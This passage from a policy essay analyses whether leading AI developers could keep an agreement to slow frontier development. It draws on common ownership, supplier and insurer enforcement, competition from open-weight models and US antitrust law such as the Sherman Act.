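| Google | Cloud services and its own chips: Anthropic, at least $114.5bn (Oct 2026) | Anthropic, 13.7% (Nov 2026); SpaceX, shares bought in 2015 | Gemini |
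| SpaceX | Data centres: Anthropic, up to $120.5bn (Nov 2026); Google, $920m a month (July 2026) | – | Grok |

A developer can also hold shares in its supplier. In October 2025 AMD, which competes with Nvidia, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips. AMD also bought $2.5 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, in "Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers" (January 2025). They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's own cloud. The staff worried that this made it costly for developers to switch, and that the cloud companies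 could see sensitive technical and commercial information. An enforcer of a restraint agreement would need both this leverage over developers and this access to information.

### What a common owner would change

*Common ownership* means that the same investor holds stakes in several competing firms. If that investor influences how the firms behave, each will count part of its rival's profit as well as its own. Suppose that each firm in the two-firm game gives its rival's profit a weight of 0.25. Mutual restraint is then worth 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 to each, and mutual racing 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. Cheating is still worth 16, because the betrayed rival earns nothing. The required discount factor falls from 0.5 to

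(16 − 12.5)/(16 − 5) = 3.5/11 ≈ 0.32.

At a weight of 0.6, mutual restraint is worth 16, and a firm gains nothing by cheating even if it never deals with its rival again.

Yet shared ownership can also weaken an agreement, as David Malueg showed in "Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals" (1992) for firms that choose how much to produce and own parts of each other. These stakes reduce what a firm gains by cheating, but they also make the firms compete less fiercely after an agreement breaks down, which weakens the punishment. If the two firms above raced less hard, so that each earned 8 instead of 4, mutual racing would count for 10 and the required discount factor would be 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58, which is higher than with no common owner. A large weight also makes the threat to race in response hard to believe. At a weight of 0.4, a firm whose rival races gets 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 if it holds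 back and 5.6 if it races too, so it does better by holding back.

If AI developers with a common owner competed less hard after an agreement broke down, the punishment for breaking it would be weaker, as in a cartel. But the race would also be slower and presumably safer, so a common owner could reduce the danger even while making a formal agreement harder to keep.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to count 13.7 per cent of Anthropic's profit as its own. If it does, Google would keep the agreement with a discount factor of at least about 0.40. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it still needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Because both firms have to keep the agreement, Google's stake helps only if Google was more likely to cheat than Anthropic.

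Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are common owners in the full sense, since each has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The harder question is whether they can influence either company. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a formula in "Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership" (2000) that weights each investor's interests by its control:

weight on the rival's profit = Σ (control of the firm × share of the rival's profit) / Σ (control of the firm × share of the firm's own profit),

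with both sums taken over all the firm's investors. Take an investor with 10 per cent of the votes and profits of each of two firms. If a founder owns the other 90 per cent of the first firm and none of the second, the first firm's weight on its rival's profit is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012. The required discount factor barely moves, from 0.50 to 0.49. If the other 90 per cent belongs to thousands of small shareholders, the same 10 per cent stake produces a weight close to 1.

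AI developers mostly resemble the first case. The stock that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic carries no votes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that the founders' special share has 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general matters. Musk controls SpaceX, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. So the large index funds, which own shares in nearly every listed company, would usually have to persuade a founder who can outvote them.

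Founders who can ignore investors can also slow development over their objections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. But eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next training run.

Investors can also influence a company without votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to the company but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Microsoft had leverage as OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and a possible employer for its staff, but it used that leverage to restore a chief executive rather than to slow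 development.

### Evidence from airlines

The best-known test of common ownership concerns airline fares. In "Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu followed American routes from 2001 to 2014 and compared fares as the airlines' shareholders changed. They estimated that tickets on the average route cost 3 to 7 per cent more than they would have under separate ownership. They also studied the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which gave BlackRock larger stakes in several airlines for reasons that had little to do with air travel. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase would have increased common ownership most.

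Other economists dispute the result. The measure that Azar and his co-authors used combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, which can change with fares for many reasons unrelated to ownership. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two in "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry" (2022). They attributed the correlation to market shares and found no effect of ownership itself. In "The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership" (2017), Pauline Kennedy and colleagues estimated a model of how airlines set prices and also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

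One proposed explanation for the original finding does not require investors to give orders. Miguel Antón and colleagues found in "Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives" (2023) that firms that share more owners with their competitors tie executives' pay less closely to performance, which gives managers less reason to compete hard. This probably would not work on AI developers, whose founders own shares worth billions of dollars.

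Even if the airline estimate is right, it measures prices, but an agreement on AI would have to restrain research. Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in "Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy" (2019) that firms with shared owners may do more research if each firm's discoveries help the others enough. AI developers learn much from one another's releases and hire one another's staff. An investor with stakes in several of them might therefore want them all to speed up, unless it took the danger of a shared disaster seriously.

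### How a supplier could punish a defector

A supplier can hurt a developer without owning any of it. If cheating in the two-firm game leads a supplier to cut the cheat off, so that it later earns 1 a period instead of 4, the required discount factor falls to

(16 − 10)/(16 − 1) = 0.4.

A cut-off has another advantage over the usual threat, because it punishes only the firm that broke the agreement. The other developers could keep complying, and the agreement could survive the breach.

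Suppliers are also well placed to notice a breach. Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in "Governing Through the Cloud" (2024) that cloud companies could keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and enforce rules against them. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even without looking at the customer's data. This would be enough to check a limit on computing power, but not a limit on capability.

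A cut-off would hurt a developer less if it could go elsewhere. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. If a developer could replace two thirds of what it lost, its later profit would fall only from 4 to 3, and the required discount factor would be 0.46, only slightly lower than without the supplier's enforcement. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, so even Nvidia could not stop every developer by withholding chips.

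TSMC is much harder to replace because it makes the advanced chips for all these designers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic called its dependence on TSMC a significant vulnerability. But TSMC sells mainly to chip designers, who sell to cloud companies, who rent to developers. It could not punish one developer without help from the companies in between, and the developer would keep the chips it already had.

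Cloud companies could also reduce a developer's sales. Their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If all three stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would start losing revenue immediately, although some customers would buy from it directly. A chip shortage, by contrast, might take years to slow a developer that already has plenty of chips.

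When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote that the company reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this clause did not appear in the formal press release. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Three weeks later, Musk said SpaceX might also need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight" (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*).

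These accounts show a supplier claiming the power to enforce restraint, but none describes SpaceX using the clause. The clause would not enforce a restraint agreement anyway, because it covers harm that Anthropic's models have already done, while the agreements discussed here would limit what developers train. And because Musk owns a competitor, Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether SpaceX was acting for safety or to slow a rival.

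Google has the same conflict of interest. Cutting Anthropic off for exceeding a limit would remove a competitor but also damage an investment worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Nobody could punish Google in the same way, because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and losing the capacity it rents from SpaceX would probably not cripple it. An agreement that relied on suppliers for enforcement would therefore bind the independent laboratories much more tightly than the companies that supply them. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that its dependence on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute".

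### Coordination through a hub

Besides punishing developers that break an agreement, a shared supplier could arrange the agreement itself by putting the same terms in its contract with every developer. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke arrangement*, in which rivals coordinate through a supplier, customer or investor they share. The shared company is the hub, its separate deals are the spokes, and the understanding among the rivals is the rim.

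The toy retailer Toys "R" Us built such an agreement among manufacturers in the early 1990s, when warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling toys at very low margins. It wanted manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the same toys it stocked. Each manufacturer valued the clubs as customers and did not want to give them up while its competitors kept selling there. So Toys "R" Us assured each manufacturer in turn that the others would go along. When manufacturers complained that a competitor was breaking the arrangement, it passed the complaints on. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of the toys bought in the United States, so few manufacturers could risk losing its orders.

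In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another to boycott the clubs. Mattel's sales to the clubs fell from over $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993, according to the court.

As the hub, Toys "R" Us solved the manufacturers' economic problem. It proposed the terms, reassured each manufacturer about the others, collected reports of cheating and could punish a manufacturer by buying less from it. A trusted chip supplier could play the same role for AI developers. But Toys "R" Us organized the agreement because warehouse clubs were undercutting its prices. A hub for AI developers would also need its own reason to want restraint.

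Using an intermediary does not protect rivals from antitrust law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded the same restrictions from each. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors, partly because each knew that the others had received the same demand. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that guitar makers had conspired when they all adopted minimum advertised prices under pressure from the retailer Guitar Center. Each maker had its own reason to please a large customer, so the plaintiffs had not shown that the makers agreed with one another.

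If Nvidia put a safety condition in every contract, and each developer accepted it whatever its rivals did, the case would resemble Guitar Center's. But a developer that fears falling behind will want to know that its rivals have accepted the same condition, which makes the case more like Toys "R" Us. A court might therefore infer an agreement among the developers from the assurance they needed before signing.

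### Why suppliers would rather see a race

Suppose a supplier earns 3 per period from a developer that restrains itself and 5 from one that races. With two developers, it earns 6 if both restrain themselves and 10 if both race. If one cheats by racing, the supplier earns 8, but only 3 if it cuts off the cheater. It would be giving up income to restore mutual restraint, which earns it less than a race.

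This supplier could come to prefer restraint if a race endangered its own business. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 to it. A race in which a disaster ends all business with probability *h* each period is worth 10/(1 − 0.9(1 − *h*)), which is less than 60 once *h* exceeds about 7 per cent. A supplier that believed the risk was above that level would want the developers to slow down. But it would still prefer that another supplier bore the cost of punishing a developer that cheated, so suppliers would also be tempted to defect.

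In 2026, the financial interests of AI developers' suppliers and investors seem to favour a race. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, amid worries that spending on AI would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of SpaceX's income comes from renting computing power to those two companies. Hindustan Times reports that Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if it meets performance targets, a condition that probably rewards growth more than caution.

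Long contracts partly protect suppliers from a slowdown, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity even if it goes unused. They also make restraint more expensive for Anthropic. Payments of about $70.7 billion fell due within a year of September 2026, while third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped releasing models could soon owe more for computing than it earned. Anthropic could bear this for a while, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised over $100 billion more in November.

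Among suppliers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued most openly against slowing down. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by September he put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). On 14 September President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, to condemn calls for a slowdown. According to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, Huang told Trump that he was right and that they would not let it happen. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* adds that Huang wanted the United States to move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products.

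He objected to a coordinated pause on the grounds that each company is responsible for deploying its own technology safely. He said a laboratory that loses control of its work can slow down or stop without waiting for the government. Freedom Bunker also quotes him as saying that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". This position makes sense if accidents mainly hurt the company that causes them. It is little help to a developer that still controls its models but believes the next generation would be too dangerous and expects its rivals to train it anyway.

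Huang resigned on 12 November after Nvidia's board began investigating an alleged relationship of his, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). He no longer speaks for the company. But Nvidia said it expected its customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption, and its income still depends on how many chips developers buy.

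### A mutual insurer

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so unlike a chip supplier it has a direct interest in restraint. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialised insurer that would cover a few major AI developers against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, which is owned by its customers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he states that it did not fund the research.

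Insurance can increase danger as well as reduce it. A firm that knows someone else will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces danger overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout lists ways insurers can prevent losses: charging riskier firms more, making firms bear part of each loss, monitoring them, requiring safety practices, and refusing to pay if they break the policy's terms. An insurer may also fund safety research.

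He thinks there is most room for improvement where existing incentives are weakest. A company that could not pay for a disaster out of its own assets has too little reason to prevent one, and a serious accident at one developer would damage every developer's reputation. In a mutual insurer, members would help pay for one another's accidents, so each would want the others to be careful and the insurer to check that they are.

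Premiums could change the payoffs in the two-firm game. If the insurer charged an extra 2 a period to any firm that raced, the payoff would be 14 for cheating and 2 for mutual racing. The required discount factor would be (14 − 10)/(14 − 2) ≈ 0.33. The charge would apply from the first period in which the insurer noticed the racing, and no other firm would have to race in retaliation. A surcharge of 6 would remove the temptation to cheat.

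Insurance premiums reflect only the losses that the insurer might have to pay. If a policy covered $20 billion and a disaster cost $2 trillion, the premium would reflect 1 per cent of the harm. The insurer would have a financial reason to prevent losses of up to $20 billion, but none to limit losses beyond that. Catastrophes are also rare, so an insurer would have few past losses on which to base a price, though nuclear operators' mutual insurers have operated despite the same difficulty.

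The members would also own the body that inspects them, so Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies applies here too. But a mutual's members would at least pay for one another's mistakes. If all the frontier developers accepted the same limits as a condition of cover, the insurer would become a hub, with the legal risks that involves.

The greatest obstacle is getting developers to join. Firms that think the danger is small would regard the premiums as too high, and their restraint matters most. If they stayed out, the careful members would pay for monitoring while their rivals raced. Trout concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to form without a law requiring developers to buy cover. He would also have the law bar pure captives, which are insurers that a single company sets up to cover only itself, because they would let a developer meet the requirement without an outsider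 judging its risks. Under such a law, the insurer could set and check the detailed terms, but the government would keep reluctant developers in the scheme.

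## Whether developers outside the agreement would undo it

A developer can stay out of a restraint agreement, just as it can stay out of an insurance scheme whose terms it dislikes. Only the members then give up sales and progress, while the outsider takes the customers they lose and benefits from any danger they avert.

Economists have found that even ordinary cartels are profitable only if nearly every firm joins. "Losses from Horizontal Merger" (Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds, 1983) models a market where some firms combine to cut output and the rest respond by producing more. In a textbook market with five identical firms, four that combine only break even, and smaller groups lose money. Restraint by AI developers would also lower their risk of disaster, so a partial agreement could still be worthwhile for them.

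Developers outside the agreement can already compete for its members' customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. Both are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. So far, open-weight models' share of revenue has been smaller than their share of usage. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a long pause would leave it selling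 models that outsiders could match at a lower price.

### What partial restraint achieves

Gan calculates what would happen if only one of three racing laboratories adopted the pace that a common rule would set. That laboratory would cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, while its two rivals would slow only to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint does little better in proportion. If one laboratory cut its share to 10 per cent, the risk would fall to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three did so.

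Gan's formulas also show which laboratories lose out. A laboratory's payoff is the sum of its ordinary value and its expected winnings from the prize, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe occurs and by a discount for waiting. The table sets ordinary value at 1 and the prize at 3, as in Gan's baseline. The payoffs, and the whole row for two restrained laboratories, were calculated from Gan's formulas and rounded results.

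| Laboratories that adopt the common pace | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two | 16–19% | 0.80–0.87 | about 2.7 |
| All three | 6% | 1.59 | – |

If one of three laboratories holds back alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent. It loses about a fifth of its payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. If two hold back, the third is so likely to win that it gains little by hurrying, so it cuts its research share to between 3 and 5 per cent. The two members do better than they would in a race, but the outsider does about three times as well as they do, and better than it would by joining. A partial agreement can therefore be worth having even though each laboratory would rather be the one outside it.

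These results depend heavily on the assumptions. When the laboratories are nearly level and one restrains itself, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's ordinary value and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small cut by one laboratory produces no response. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that the three laboratories have equal resources, add equally to the danger and estimate it correctly. An outsider that thought the danger was small would not slow down merely because it was winning.

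Restraint may also attract newcomers, and in Gan's model laboratories race harder when there are more of them. With two laboratories, each would accept a month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 per cent. The threshold rises to 8.3 per cent with three laboratories and 10.6 per cent with four, because each laboratory takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has more rivals for the prize. As the number of laboratories grows from two to three to four, research shares rise from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, the model's maximum, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent.

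In this calculation, Gan assumes that each new laboratory has its own full supply of computing power and that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard instead, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

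### How far behind the outsiders are

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies, these estimates also roughly indicate how far China trails. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September by comparing the length of tasks models can complete.

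The lag looks longer for hacking, one of the abilities that most worry supporters of pacing. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured the gap again in October with a newer Chinese model.

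*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

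The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Meta, whose recent models are closed, is closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about 155 on Epoch AI's index, a score that Anthropic and OpenAI models had reached two months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, but an agreement without Meta would probably leave out a closer rival than any in China.

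### How long the leaders could wait

Suppose that outsiders are *ℓ* months behind the agreement's members and normally advance as fast. If the members stop, the outsiders catch up after *ℓ* months. If the members go at half speed instead, the outsiders catch up after 2*ℓ* months, by which time the members have also given up *ℓ* months of progress. Members can therefore delay their progress by a total of *ℓ* months before they lose their lead, whether they stop or slow down. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

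But outsiders may slow down too if they learn from the leaders' models. Let *s* be the share of their progress that depends on the leaders' continuing to advance. If the leaders slow to a fraction *g* of their normal speed, the outsiders slow to (1 − *s*) + *sg*, and the gap closes at a rate of

(1 − *s*) + *sg* − *g* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*).

If the leaders have a lead of *ℓ* and a share *s* of the outsiders' progress depends on theirs, the leaders can delay for a total of *ℓ*/(1 − *s*) before the outsiders catch up. With a four-month lead, two thirds of the outsiders' progress would have to depend on the leaders' for the delay to reach the extra year that Amodei hoped for. With a six-month lead, half would be enough.

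Nobody has measured *s*, but some evidence suggests it is above zero. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's model did well on general tests but poorly on hacking tests run by British and American government institutes. It scored 32.2 per cent on turning software flaws into working attacks, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have few examples of advanced hacking to learn from.

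This would explain the uneven results, but it does not prove the accusation, because Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking. Outsiders would also keep learning from the leaders' existing models for some time after a pause began, because those models would still be on sale. Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders would then have no new outputs to copy, but they would gain customers.

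Amodei wants to hold outsiders back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed measures against China: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. If such measures kept outsiders to 60 per cent of the leaders' normal speed, the leaders could slow to that speed indefinitely without losing ground. But governments control export restrictions, so a private agreement would still depend on government action.

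### Who stayed out, and why

Zuckerberg was the most prominent head of an American laboratory not to join the September call. He believes laboratories already have enough reason to be careful. On that view, Meta would gain only slower rivals from an agreement, and it could have those without joining. Some Meta employees signed the July letter, but the letter was a request only for tools, so their signatures do not show that they would want Meta to accept a limit now.

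Chinese state media objected to both the plan's terms and China's exclusion. They described the call as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily likened the plan to a club that writes its rules before saying who is invited, and objected that a global framework without China "is not quite global". The Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

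The accusation has some basis. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead, and Anthropic wrote in an essay on scenarios for 2028 that democracies' main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. An agreement designed to keep China behind gives Chinese developers no reason to slow down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Rival companies cannot make that threat by themselves.

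President Trump objected for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026). *AI slow down*, Kumari's paper, adds that Amodei himself accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

### Whether the leaders are enough

The agreement may not need outsiders at first. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If only those two can build the next dangerous model, an agreement between them would delay it for everyone. The calculation from Gan's formulas also suggests that two of three firms could remove most of the risk if the third understood the danger.

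The delay helps only if the leaders use it to make later models safer. Gan's calibration follows a judgement by the AI Futures Project in assuming that a one-year pause before the most dangerous period would cut the risk from the race that followed from 75 to 40 per cent. The same formula gives about 54 per cent for a seven-month pause and 63 per cent for a four-month one. On these assumptions, even a short lead is worth using to pause, although most of the risk would remain.

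The leaders' safety research would protect the public from an outsider's model only if the outsider applied that research. AISI's testers met few obstacles when they asked recent open-weight models to attack computer systems, and once such a model is released, its developer cannot recall it or stop others from removing its safeguards. An agreement among the leaders therefore cannot prevent a dangerous open-weight model, but it can delay one and give potential victims time to prepare.

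### A promise to resume

Members can limit their losses by agreeing in advance that the restraint ends if an outsider comes within a certain distance of their capabilities. No member would then have to keep restraining itself while an outsider overtook it, which makes the agreement easier to join and to defend to shareholders. Anthropic has already made its willingness to pause depend on what its competitors do.

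But this clause lets an outsider end the agreement, whether or not it means to. A Chinese laboratory could trigger the clause by doing well on a public benchmark, even if its model was much weaker in practice. The clause also gives members that want to race an excuse to leave, because they can cite whichever estimate of the lag suits them. In late 2026 the estimates ranged from about two months to seven, depending on the test and the date.

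Worse, members may be able to predict when the agreement will end. If they expect an outsider to catch up in the spring, each has reason to prepare to race in the winter, and so to suspect the others of doing the same. In the two-firm game, if both firms know which period is the last, neither restrains itself even in the first. An unpredictable end does less harm, provided the chance of it coming in any one period is low enough.

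In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Laboratories that paused for a year would therefore advance twice as fast when they resumed, though they would also have another year of safety research to draw on. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that when two countries pause, each has less and less time to respond to a secret advance by the other, so they need more and more monitoring. Cooperation can fail before the weaker country catches up.

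A more careful clause would let members speed up only as much as they need to stay ahead, and return to the agreed pace if the outsider fell back. It would also name the test and the independent evaluator who applies it. Members would then have less reason to leave the agreement hastily, but their pace would depend on developers that had made no commitments.

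## Whether antitrust law permits an agreement to slow down

An agreement is easier to keep if it names a test, an evaluator and a pace of development, but those details also make it easier to prove in court. American antitrust law forbids some agreements among competitors regardless of their purpose, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly may well be one of them.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

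Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under the Act, though it reserves criminal prosecution for price-fixing and similar schemes. State attorneys general can also sue. Customers can recover three times what an illegal agreement cost them, and can collect the whole sum from any one of the firms involved.

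Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a firm that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. An agreement does not have to be written, however. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of a conscious commitment to a common scheme, but said the evidence could be circumstantial. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so.

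The law therefore allows two developers to each hold back for fear that the other would race in response, as long as neither has given the other an assurance. But firms that are already racing would find it very hard to switch to restraint together without exchanging assurances.

Developers can face antitrust liability even if they give the assurances in public. In *Petroleum Products* (1990), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a jury could infer an agreement on fuel prices partly from the oil companies' public announcements. The FTC can even act against an offer to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with analysts how the company would end a price war with its only rival. Anthropic's conditional pledge in June has a similar form, although it concerns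 safety rather than prices.

Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, the court decides how to judge it. Under the *rule of reason*, the plaintiffs must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market. The firms can reply that it also helped competition, and the plaintiffs can then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would have helped as much. Defendants win most cases under this test. Other agreements are *illegal per se*, meaning the court condemns them without hearing any justification. Courts usually treat agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output this way because the probability of harm "is so high", as the Supreme Court explained in a passage Felstead quotes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984).

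A joint pause looks like a limit on output because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products that customers would have bought. A joint slowdown limits how good those products become. The two-firm game would not reassure a judge, because the firms' gains from holding back together may come at their customers' expense.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play a season without agreeing on some rules. This exception is unlikely to help AI developers, since each can build a model without any agreement from its rivals. According to Holland & Knight, the choice of test is likely to decide the case, and a safety justification probably would not save a *naked* restraint, one whose only purpose is to restrict production. The firm's lawyers expect a court to view rivals much more favorably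 if they invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

### Danger as a defence

Developers would say that their agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would design buildings less carefully, and that people would die as a result.

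The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that even under the rule of reason, judges may consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for a particular industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Court called the society's defence a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Act. It added that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can kill people if their makers are careless, so an exception for dangerous products would in effect repeal the statute.

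So even under the more lenient test, developers could not defend an agreement by arguing that AI is too dangerous for a race. They would need a justification that concerns competition, such as that customers cannot judge a model's safety and common rules let them buy with confidence. That argument could justify a shared testing standard, but it is much harder to see how it would justify a later release date for everyone.

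In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a restraint is lawful if it serves a good cause. About a hundred private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer, for $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. In 1983 they refused to take new cases until the city raised the rates, and the city agreed within about two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that the increase had improved legal defence for the poor, but it still held the boycott illegal per se.

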